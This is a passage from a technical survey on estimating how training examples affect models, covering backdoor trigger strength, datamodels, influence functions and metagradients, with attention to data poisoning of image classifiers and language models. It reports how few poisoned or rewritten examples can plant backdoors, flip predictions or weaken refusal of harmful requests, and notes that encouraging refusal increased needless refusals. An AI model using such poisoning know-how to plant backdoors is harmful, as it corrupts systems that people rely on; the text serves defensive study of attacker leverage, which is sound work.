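By the same calculation as before, nearly all the halves in experiment 2 contained between about 1,150 and 1,350 poisoned images, and nearly all the 30% subsets contained between about 650 and 850. The models had probably finished learning the trigger by the higher range, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned images. The 30% subsets also had 40% fewer clean images, and because every model made 24 passes over its data, the models trained on them received about 40% fewer updates. Either change could have made the models less certain about triggered images. The share of poisoned images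 was about 5% in both settings, so it alone cannot explain the difference.

Curves for language models can level off too. *TARE* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a model with 410 million parameters was fully effective with 250 poisoned documents, and that using more did not increase the trigger's effect on the model's output.

### Why one strength can mislead about leverage

Attacker leverage is the total rise from g(0), while strength is the rise from adding one poisoned image, so ranking triggers by strength can put the less dangerous one first. In an invented example, one trigger raises the margin by 12 over the first 100 poisoned images and by 0.002 for each image after that. A second trigger adds 0.01 per image throughout. At k = 250, the second trigger is five times as strong, but it has raised the margin by only 2.5, compared with 12.3 for the first.

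The error can go the other way for an outside attacker who can place only a few examples. If a trigger has almost no effect until the training set contains 150 examples of it, a high strength measured at 250 is little evidence of what 20 could achieve. Training on random halves of a heavily poisoned pool doesn't measure the effect of so few examples, because each half contains many more.

A strength near zero correctly predicts that removing one poisoned image will change almost nothing, but it doesn't imply that removing all of them will also change nothing. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same problem in clean data, using a picture of a plane against a blue sky. If every large subset of the training data contains enough similar pictures, the model always classifies this one correctly, and no single training image seems to matter even though the group matters a great deal. Smaller subsets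 sometimes lack most of the group, which reveals its effect.

However, smaller subsets are worse for measuring effects that depend on a handful of images. Suppose a model classifies an unusual picture correctly only if three particular training images are all present. A random half of the training set contains all three in about one run in eight, but a random tenth does so in only one run in a thousand. No single value of q suits every feature, so Ilyas and colleagues repeated their measurements at 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%. Khaddaj and colleagues could see that 50% was too high in experiment 2 because they had planted the poisoned images and knew which ones they were. A defender with an unfamiliar dataset would have to try several values of q.

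### From one pool to another

Random selection makes the results causal, but only for the pool and learning algorithm in the experiment. Changing only the trigger can change the range over which a curve rises. Experiments 2 and 4 both poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a dirty-label attack, but they used different triggers. The attack in experiment 4 was even more successful, with 99.2% of triggered images receiving the attacker's label, yet the strength estimates still separated poisoned images from clean ones at q = 50%. A defender therefore cannot use a measurement on one trigger to determine how many examples of another trigger are enough, let alone what a different network would learn.

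Each new pool requires a new set of models. Khaddaj and colleagues trained each model in about 40 seconds, running three at a time on each of 16 V100 graphics processors, so one experiment with 100,000 models took roughly a day. This was feasible because the networks and images were small. If each model took one processor a full day to train, the same experiment would need about 270 years of processor time. Linear datamodels get more information from each run by estimating the effects of all training examples at once, but they still need many retrained models.

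Researchers who work with larger models usually choose a few poison counts and train a few times at each. *SilentCall* (2026), for example, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter language model. It found that near the threshold, the random seed determined whether the backdoor took hold. It used four seeds for each combination of counts in that region. If two of four runs succeed, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

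## Predicting the effect of training examples with a linear model

Counting the red-square images in each training run measures the effect of one feature at a time, and requires knowing which images have it. A datamodel is a formula, usually linear, that predicts the margin on one target example from the list of training examples used. Fitting a datamodel to the same kind of runs estimates the effect of every training example at once. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the method and tested it mainly on CIFAR-10.

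### Fitting a datamodel

To build a datamodel for a target example z:

1. Draw a random subset S′ of the training set, for example half of it.
2. Train a model on S′ and record its margin on z.
3. Repeat with many new subsets.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded margins from which examples each subset contained.

The formula is

predicted margin on z = θ₀ + (sum of wᵢ over the examples i in S′),

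where θ₀ is a constant and wᵢ is the weight of training example i, the predicted change in the margin when i joins the training set. If θ₀ is 0.5 and the only examples in S′ with nonzero weights have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, the prediction is 0.8. The formula uses only the presence or absence of each example and ignores its content.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the weights that minimise the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, which fits the expectation that a prediction depends on a small part of the training set. Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 trained models predicted the margins for new subsets worse than penalised ones fitted to only 10,000, because small errors in each of the 50,000 weights add up.

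Training the models takes the most computation, but the same models can be used for every target. "Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" trained 300,000 models on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and used them to fit 60,000 datamodels, one for each test and training image. At the reported speed of 40,000 models a day on eight A100 graphics processors, training them all takes about a week. The datamodel for a training image was fitted using only the models trained without that image.

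To test the predictions, they drew new random halves, trained 100 models on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. It was this high partly because it pools all the test images, some of which are easier than others whatever the subset, but the relationship also held within single images. Averaging over 100 models removes the run-to-run noise, which no formula could predict, so the predictions would match the margin from a single run less closely.

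Removing chosen examples is a harder test than removing random ones, and a more relevant one, because attackers choose their examples deliberately. For each target, Ilyas and colleagues selected between 10 and 1,280 training images in several ways, removed them, and retrained 20 times. The datamodel predicts that the margin will fall by the sum of the removed images' weights. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite photographs. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had almost no effect, as predicted.

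### How few examples can flip a prediction

The largest positive weights usually belong to training images that look like the target and share its label, and the largest negative weights to similar images from other classes. Ilyas and colleagues used the positive weights to search for the smallest set of images whose removal makes models misclassify the target on average. For each of 300 random test images, they removed the 10 training images with the highest weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. Removing the estimated number of images and retraining gave 67% of the targets a negative average margin, and removing 20% more images than estimated raised this to 92%.

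For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to flip the prediction. (The paper's introduction gives the figure of 200, while its detailed results say 250 or fewer.) For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Removing 25,000 random images lowered average accuracy only from 93.0% to 89.6%.

An adversary can flip a prediction with even fewer examples by relabelling them instead of removing them. For each target, the researchers found the wrong class that models scored highest and gave that label to the training images with the largest weights. Relabelling 35 images per target, or 0.07% of the training set, flipped the predictions for half of the test images. Like removal, relabelling a lookalike takes away evidence for the correct class, but it also adds evidence for the wrong one.

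Both numbers are lower bounds on the influence of an attacker who targets a single photograph. A better search might find smaller sets, because the examples with the highest weights are not necessarily the most effective combination. But the experiments assume a strong attacker who knows the whole dataset, has trained hundreds of thousands of models on it, and can delete or relabel any example. An outsider who can only publish new material cannot delete or relabel existing examples. Each set is also specific to its target, so an attacker who wants to change many predictions needs many sets.

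The search takes much less computation for simple models. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) studied logistic regression, a linear classifier, on text tasks with two possible answers. The researchers estimated how removing each training example would change the predicted probability, using influence functions, which measure how fast an output changes as one example is given slightly more or less weight. They then added up the largest changes until the total was enough to flip the prediction. An improved version recalculates the influences as if the chosen examples were gone and looks for a smaller set among them. For movie reviews represented by word counts, this reduced the average set size from 247 to 151.

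The method worked far better on some tasks than on others. Both percentages in the table are shares of all test examples. BERT is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers.

| Task | Search found a set | Removing the set and retraining flipped the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 78% | 78% |
| Tweet sentiment, BERT | 90% | 68% |
| Essay grades, word counts | 12% | 11% |

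In one case, a classifier wrongly marked a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training example, an unfavourable review that also mentioned sex and drugs, corrected the mistake. Yang and colleagues also found that some confident predictions depended on small sets of training examples, so a high predicted probability does not show that a prediction is hard to change. A failed search for such a set does not show this either, because the method relies on approximations and tries examples in only one order.

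### From weights to feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues showed that datamodel weights also give feature strength. Suppose p of the n training examples have the feature, and let z be one of them. The runs for z leave it out, so a subset draws on p − 1 other examples with the feature and n − p without it. Consider random subsets of m examples that contain exactly k with the feature. Each of the p − 1 is present with probability k ÷ (p − 1), and each of the rest with probability (m − k) ÷ (n − p). The datamodel's average prediction over these subsets is therefore

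θ₀ + k × (average weight on examples with the feature) + (m − k) × (average weight on the rest).

Because m is fixed, increasing k by one adds the first average and subtracts the second, so

strength at z ≈ (average weight on examples with the feature) − (average weight on the rest).

Averaging over all the examples z that have the feature gives the feature's strength.

In the weight matrix below, images A, B and C have a red square and D to G do not. Each row is the datamodel for one target.

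| Target | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Average, red square | Average, rest | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The red square's strength is the average of the last column, 0.6. The formula in Khaddaj and colleagues' Lemma 1 counts z itself among the examples with the feature. This matters in a table this small, but with 500 red-square images it changes the first average by only one part in 500.

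The full matrix, which has a row for every training image, estimates the strength of any feature without further training. Khaddaj and colleagues use it to search for the strongest feature. But a linear formula gives the same strength for every k, so the estimate is best read as the slope near k = qp, the typical count in a random subset.

The error in Lemma 1 is at most C × √e × n^(1/4), where e is the datamodel's mean squared error over random subsets and C is an unspecified constant. The factor n^(1/4) allows for a datamodel that is accurate overall but poor at one particular count k. A given count may occur in only about one subset in √n, so the mean squared error at that count could be about √n times e. For n = 50,000, n^(1/4) is about 15. In the earlier example, a backdoor that raises the margin by 10 over 499 images has an average strength of about 0.02. If C were 1, guaranteeing an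 error below that would require a datamodel with a typical error of about 0.0013. The guarantee is too weak to be much use in practice, so the case for the formula depends on how well it matches direct measurement.

Khaddaj and colleagues compared the two estimates for individual images in their eight experiments. Their plots show a strong linear relationship for poisoned images and no noticeable relationship for clean ones, but they report no correlation coefficient. Both estimates came from the same training runs, so chance variation would tend to shift them in the same direction. The agreement shows that the weights hold much the same information as the counts. A test on fresh runs would be stronger evidence that either estimate is accurate.

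### Why a linear formula can work

Surprisingly, a weighted sum can predict the result of training a neural network. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation that depends very little on how neural networks work. They use harmonic analysis, which splits a function into simple components, much as Fourier analysis splits a sound into frequencies. The function here is the expected margin, and its inputs are the presence or absence of each training example.

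Take a training pool with only two examples, a and b, each of which enters with probability one half. Let xₐ be +1 if a is present and −1 if it is absent, and define x_b in the same way. If the margin is 0 with neither example, 1 with either one alone and 4 with both, then

margin = 1.5 + xₐ + x_b + 0.5 xₐx_b.

The numbers in front of the terms are Fourier coefficients. Those of xₐ and x_b, both 1, are first-order because each term involves a single example. The 0.5 is second-order and measures how the effect of one example depends on the other. No linear formula can represent that interaction, and the best one is −0.5 plus 2 for each example present:

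| Examples present | Margin | Linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The weight of 2 is the average effect of adding an example, which is 1 when the other example is absent and 3 when it is present. This weight is twice the first-order coefficient because adding an example raises x by two, from −1 to +1. The mean squared error is 0.25, the square of the second-order coefficient.

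Saunshi and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of training examples that enter independently with probability q. Without a penalty, each datamodel weight is the example's first-order coefficient divided by √(q(1 − q)). The mean squared error is the sum of the squares of all coefficients of second order or higher. They also show that the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. This could hide a backdoor whose effect is spread over hundreds of images, since each image's weight might be small enough to be set to zero.

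A linear formula therefore works when interactions between examples contribute little. To bound their contribution, Saunshi and colleagues use noise stability. They draw one random subset and make a second by redrawing each example's presence with probability 1 − ρ. The two subsets are identical at ρ = 1 and unrelated at ρ = 0. Noise stability, h(ρ), is the average product of the margins from the two subsets. Dividing it by h(1), the average squared margin, gives a normalised version H(ρ), and

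share of the average squared margin that the best linear formula misses ≤ (1 − H(ρ)) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

If H(0.1) is 0.95, the linear formula's error is at most 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 5%. High stability is plausible for large datasets because two random halves usually produce models with similar margins. About 44% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a normalised stability above 0.9.

This is weaker support for datamodels than it seems, because the squared margin includes the constant term. If an image's margin averages 10 and varies by about 1, its stability will be close to 1 even if a linear formula explains none of the variation. Saunshi and colleagues found the worst fit for images with average margins near zero, partly because the constant term is small for those images. An attacker can also flip the predictions for those images most easily.

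### A cheaper test of fit

Noise stability also shows how good the best linear formula could be without anyone having to fit it. Let B₀ be the square of the constant term, B₁ the sum of the squared first-order coefficients, B₂ the corresponding sum for pairs, and so on. Then

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

Saunshi and colleagues measure h at a few values of ρ and fit a quadratic curve to estimate B₀ and B₁. Subtracting both from h(1) leaves the mean squared error of the best linear formula.

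Estimating that error to within δ requires a number of trained models that grows as 1/δ³, regardless of the number of training examples N. Fitting and testing an ordinary linear regression could take a number that grows as N/δ². With N = 50,000 and δ = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the estimate requires 1,000 models and the regression could take 5 million. The gap narrows when few examples matter, because the number of models required to fit a lasso then grows only with the logarithm of N.

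The experiment still required training 36,000 models. Saunshi and colleagues drew 600 pairs of subsets from a pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at each of three values of ρ, and trained ten models on every subset. They estimated that a linear formula would leave less than 10% of the average squared margin unexplained for almost half of the test images. The estimates were noisy, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between those at two choices of ρ. The test also doesn't produce the formula's weights, so it can show that a datamodel is worth fitting but cannot replace one.

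### When single effects do not add up

A datamodel predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' weights. This prediction can be wrong even if the datamodel's errors on random subsets are small, because random subsets almost never leave out a whole group. A random half of the training set leaves out all 20 members of a given group about once in a million draws, so the datamodel can be badly wrong about that case with little effect on its average error. Saunshi and colleagues bound the error for a group of size r by the datamodel's root-mean-square error divided by (1 − q)^(r/2), where q is the fraction of the training set in each random subset. For a group of 20 and q of one half, the bound is about 1,000 times the root-mean-square error.

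They also give a case in which the failure really is exponential. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly whenever its training set contains more than half of a group of related examples, and let the output be 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If q is well above one half, nearly every subset contains enough of these examples. Removing one then changes the output only if the subset had the minimum number needed, which becomes exponentially less likely as the group grows. The table shows each effect for q = 75%, averaged over random subsets.

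| Size of the group | Effect of removing the whole group | Sum of the effects of removing each example alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 51 | 1.00 | 0.0032 | 310 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.0000034 | 290,000 |

Poisoned examples can behave like this group, because they all teach the same association. An auditor who scored each poisoned image separately could conclude they were all harmless, even though together they controlled the model's answer. To learn what a suspicious group does, the auditor has to retrain without all of it.

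Additivity doesn't always fail, since Ilyas and colleagues made accurate predictions for groups of up to 1,280 images. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that using the margin helps. The probability of a correct answer levels off because it cannot exceed 1, but the margin can keep growing. If the probability follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of related examples rises, its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong, follow a straight line. The effects of single examples on the log-odds then add up exactly, and the margin is a similar quantity.

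But margins can level off too, as they did in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment 2 for models trained on random halves of the training data. Adding up linear-model weights fitted to those margins would greatly underestimate the effect of removing all the poison.

### From small models to large ones

Nobody can retrain a large language model hundreds of thousands of times, so researchers often have to use small models to estimate how training data affects large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changes in training data affect small and large models in the same way. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets. Six sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from data-selection methods. They then checked whether the training sets that gave small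 models a low loss on a test also gave the largest model a low loss on it.

Losses for a model with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those for the 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much computation. The correlation could be high even on tests where the small model did no better than guessing. When the larger model used 370 times as much computation as the smaller one, the correlation remained high on four of six tests but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. For individual test items, correlations were strong for most of HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, but weaker in SQuAD.

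This is only indirect evidence about poisoning, because the ten training sets differed in most of their content, whereas a poisoned corpus may differ from a clean one by a few hundred documents. Also, a high correlation means that small and large models respond in the same direction, but the same number of documents could still affect one more than the other.

In a second experiment, the researchers used TRAK, a gradient-based method, to score the influence of individual training examples on small image classifiers. They then used these scores to predict how the loss of the largest classifier would vary across random training subsets. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 when the scores came from the largest classifier itself and 0.19 when they came from one 1,000 times smaller. The smaller classifier's scores were therefore almost as accurate, but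 even the largest classifier's scores predicted the losses poorly, partly because training is random and partly because of the method.

Ilyas and colleagues found a similar pattern with their more accurate datamodels. Weights fitted to ResNet-9 also predicted, though less accurately, how removing training images would affect ResNet-18, a larger network.

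## Estimating influence with gradients

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models to fit their CIFAR-10 datamodels. Influence functions also estimate how training examples affect a model's predictions, but they need only a single training run. Yang and colleagues used them to search for small decisive sets of examples. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

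### Predicted and true effects in a small model

Give each training example i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss. A weight of 1 is normal, 0 leaves the example out, and 2 counts it twice. The model output is then a function of all the weights, and a first-order Taylor expansion approximates that function with a straight line:

predicted output = (output with every weight at 1) + (sum over i of Iᵢ × (wᵢ − 1))

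Here Iᵢ is the influence of example i, the derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ. The predicted effect of removing the example is −Iᵢ. Adding a new example raises its weight from 0 to 1, so the predicted effect is the derivative at weight 0.

Both the predicted and the true effect are easy to calculate for a model with one parameter. Suppose the model predicts y as θx, and least squares sets θ to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². In the existing data, let the sum of x² be 100 and the fitted slope 2. A new example with input x and label y has a residual of r = y − 2x, and

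predicted change in θ = xr ÷ 100

true change in θ = xr ÷ (100 + x²).

The prediction leaves out the x² that the new example adds to the denominator. The table shows the consequences when the new example's label is 0.

| Input x of the new example | Predicted change in slope | True change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.0198 |
| 10 | −2 | −1 |
| 30 | −18 | −1.8 |

The prediction is accurate to about 1% for an ordinary example but ten times too large for an extreme one. This is because the linear prediction keeps falling as x grows, while the true slope can never fall below 0. Adding many ordinary examples causes the same kind of error. With 100 copies of the ordinary example, the predicted change is −2 and the true change is −1.

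For removals, the prediction is instead too small, because the true denominator is 100 − x². Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals, even in logistic regression, when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

### Why deep networks have no simple formula

Least squares and logistic regression have convex losses, which are bowl-shaped. Training ends at the bottom of the bowl, where the weighted loss gradients of all the examples add up to zero. They must still add up to zero after a small change in the weights, and differentiating that condition gives a closed formula:

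Iᵢ = −(gradient of the output) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on example i)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the one-parameter model, with half the squared error as the loss, H is 100 and the loss gradient is −xr, so the formula gives xr ÷ 100, as before.

Deep networks break these assumptions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that deep networks are rarely trained to convergence and that their loss surfaces are often flat or curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. The final parameters also depend on where training started and the order of the data, so the loss surface alone does not determine them. H is also enormous, with 100 trillion entries for a ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters.

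Earlier methods therefore use approximations. The simplest compares gradients and ignores curvature. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections, and EK-FAC replaces H with a much simpler matrix for each layer of the network. Researchers often also add a constant to the curvature so that they can invert H, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the result then no longer estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining.

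According to *Delta-Influence*, the approximations EK-FAC and TRAK often fail at the task that matters most to a defender, which is tracing a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour to the training examples responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on language models. They confirmed which sentences had taught each model a certain fact or grammatical pattern by training the model with and without the sentences that contained it. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

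### Differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiate the final output through the whole training process instead of using the formula. A computer can do this because training is a long sequence of arithmetic operations.

The one-parameter model again shows how this works. A training step on an example with weight w and learning rate η is

new θ = θ + ηwx(y − θx).

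Increasing w changes θ at a rate of ηxr, where r is the residual at that moment. Each later step, on an example with input x′, multiplies the change by 1 − ηx′². The influence on the final θ is therefore

ηxr × (product of 1 − ηx′² over all later steps).

If ηx′² is 0.01 at every step, each step multiplies the effect by 0.99, and 37% of it remains after 100 more steps. In a neural network, large matrices replace these factors. The computer works backwards from the final output and adds up each example's contributions from all the steps that used it. The calculation doesn't require a convex loss or training to convergence.

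*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a metagradient, a gradient with respect to a choice made before training begins. The backward calculation needs the model's state at every training step, which is too much to store. The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. The numbers of saved states and reruns grow only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

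A derivative predicts the effect of a real change only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Standard training routines are often not smooth. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to them, many of the metagradients were infinite. Wider networks, a different placement of normalisation layers and a scaled-down final output made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the estimates then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. Either way, the estimates describe the modified procedure, and the original might respond differently to poison.

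Metagradients can also make attacks stronger. Engstrom and colleagues used them to alter a small fraction of CIFAR-10, lowering overall accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. Anyone who judged an adversary's influence by that earlier attack would have underestimated the damage by a factor of 14. The metagradient attack assumes full knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm, which the researchers had made smooth.

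### One model or the average of many

MAGIC predicts what one particular model would have done with different training data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so that the same weights always produce the same model. They justify this by splitting the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + (variance of the output between runs)

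The expected squared error of a predicted margin is the squared difference between the prediction and the average margin over training runs, plus the variance between runs. The first part depends on how well the method captures the effect of the data. Suppose a method predicts a margin of 1.2, the average over runs is 1.0, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and even a perfect prediction of the average would leave 0.25. If all randomness in training is fixed, the variance is zero.

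Attacker leverage, however, is a property of the algorithm, because an outside attacker does not know which random choices the developer's training run will make. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many random seeds perfectly predicts the algorithm's average behaviour. The number of seeds needed depends on how much the influence scores vary between runs.

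Influence scores can vary a great deal between training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic and scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rank correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09. Even at the highest of these, 0.09, the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements implies that two independent averages would need about 91 seeds each to reach a correlation of 0.9. Broad patterns were more stable, and the same types of data had unusually large scores in every run. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which applies MAGIC to fine-tuning documents, warns that scores from one seed can contain noise that the usual checks on that seed do not reveal.

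### Tests with random deletions

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and measured the loss on a test example. They repeated this with many random subsets and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

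MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute terms. The TRAK and EK-FAC predictions were so far off in scale that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. Scale matters for measuring leverage, because a correct ranking of examples doesn't show how many of them an attacker needs. However, the comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because fixing the random choices makes effects specific to one run part of the target, and methods designed to predict average behaviour cannot capture them.

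The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) later reported that MAGIC's correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on simple stories, the correlation stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

MAGIC has not worked as well for language models trained from scratch. When Lee and colleagues applied it to all 30,518 training steps of a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards through training. Growth of 0.4% per step compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, whereas 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the metagradient's size removed the infinities, but the scores'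 correlation with retraining results was then only 0.17 to 0.22.

Short stretches of training gave much better results. For a model with 152 million parameters, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99 in four stretches of 100 steps each. But poisoned documents in a pre-training corpus can affect a model over thousands of steps, and a score for a short stretch doesn't show whether their effect lasts.

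### The cost of many queries

For each query, meaning each output to explain, MAGIC in practice takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. On CIFAR-10, that is about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so 500 test images would take about 125 hours. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for one query, but their total time hardly increases with more queries.

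Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed by measuring combinations of queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass for the sum of two outputs gives the sum of their influence scores. They run a limited number of these passes, called replays, on chosen combinations, then estimate each query's scores with the closest-matching mixture of the measured combinations. Each replay also needs an extra forward calculation to find that mixture.

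The table shows the correlations for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. The sketched results come from SPELL, the version of the method designed to predict the effects of removal.

| Replays | CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50, sketched | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, sketched | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, full MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the replays, the sketched method loses more than half of the accuracy. It still does better than measuring random combinations, which gives 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with 50 replays. A second version, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the influence scores themselves. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, its relative error is only 0.16, but its correlation with retraining is 0.34, lower than SPELL's. Relative error gives most weight to queries with large scores, while the correlation counts every query equally.

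Measuring a backdoor's average effect doesn't require this compromise, because the average margin over all triggered test images is a single output, and one replay gives every training example's influence on it. Sketching is useful for finding which examples affect each of hundreds of images.

### Altering the influential examples

An attacker who can edit training examples, and not just reweight them, can do harm even through an example with a low influence score. In the one-parameter model, an example with input 1 and label 2 lies exactly on the fitted line, so its influence is zero and removing it changes nothing. But changing its label to 0 lowers the slope by 0.02. To first order, the effect of an edit is the influence of the new version minus that of the old one.

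In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence estimates can guide such edits. They used EK-FAC to make small changes to 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images to try to make a model assign one test image to a chosen class. They ran 2,000 trials, one for each combination of 200 test images and ten classes.

The probability of the chosen class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. That class was the model's top prediction in 37% of trials after the attack, up from 10% before. The starting figure is exactly 10% because each image's original prediction is one of the ten classes. In the 1,800 trials where the chosen class was not already the top prediction, the attack made it the top prediction in 547, or 30%.

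The edits worked much better than random noise of the same size, and better than replacing one training image with a mislabelled copy of the test image. Replacing 100 images with such copies worked even better, but a person would notice those copies much more easily.

Rosser and colleagues also report several failures:

- The main trials retrained the model for only the last of ten passes over the data, and the effect generally weakened when more of the training took place on the altered images.
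- Edits designed for one type of network sometimes worked on another, but the effect was weaker and depended on the classes involved.
- In a language model with 8 million parameters, editing 100 stories usually moved the probabilities of animal names in the intended direction, but the intended name overtook the original at only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

They conclude that there is no good evidence that the current attacks would survive full pre-training or later fine-tuning. These attacks targeted single predictions and used edits meant to be inconspicuous, so their failure doesn't show that other kinds of poisoning would fail.

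Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared changing the weight of influential examples with changing their content. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers to encourage or discourage abstention.

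Deleting and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting changed abstention strongly in both directions, more than rewriting random examples did.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusal of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table gives scores on HarmBench, which tests for such refusals, and higher scores are safer. The model scored 0.841 when trained on the unaltered data. The middle column is for the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most favourable to refusal.

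| Change to the examples | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly favour refusal lowered the score slightly instead of raising it. Reweighting random examples produced changes about as large, so the effects of reweighting may be noise. Rewriting the answers to discourage refusal had a large effect even when the examples were chosen at random. Choosing examples by influence made the effect clearly larger on three of five tests of harmful requests, but random examples did about as well or slightly better on the other two. The content of the new answers therefore mattered more than the choice of examples. Encouraging refusal also worsened the score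 on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252.

The study used EK-FAC, so it doesn't show whether exact metagradients would have predicted the effects of deletion and doubling. Even better predictions of those effects wouldn't measure what an attacker gains by writing new answers.

### From random deletions to coordinated additions

MAGIC's high correlations were measured by deleting random examples, whose effects largely cancel. Suppose the influences of 50,000 training images on some output follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Removing 500 random images typically changes the predicted output by about 22s. Removing the 500 with the largest positive influence changes it by about 1,330s, or 60 times as much. A linear estimate that is accurate for small changes may be far off for large ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels on chosen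 groups as well as random ones, but the MAGIC tests used only random ones.

Lee and colleagues' results show that a group of examples can matter a great deal even when its members' influence scores nearly cancel. Worked arithmetic examples had scores close to zero on average, with many large positive and negative values. The model solved none of 200 test problems when the researchers removed all of these examples from part of the training, but solved 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks instead.

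Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes keeping higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which describe how examples interact, rather than only adding up the influences of individual examples. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if those terms shrink fast enough. So far, the evidence that they shrink fast enough comes from a small set of experiments on microgpt, a very small language model.

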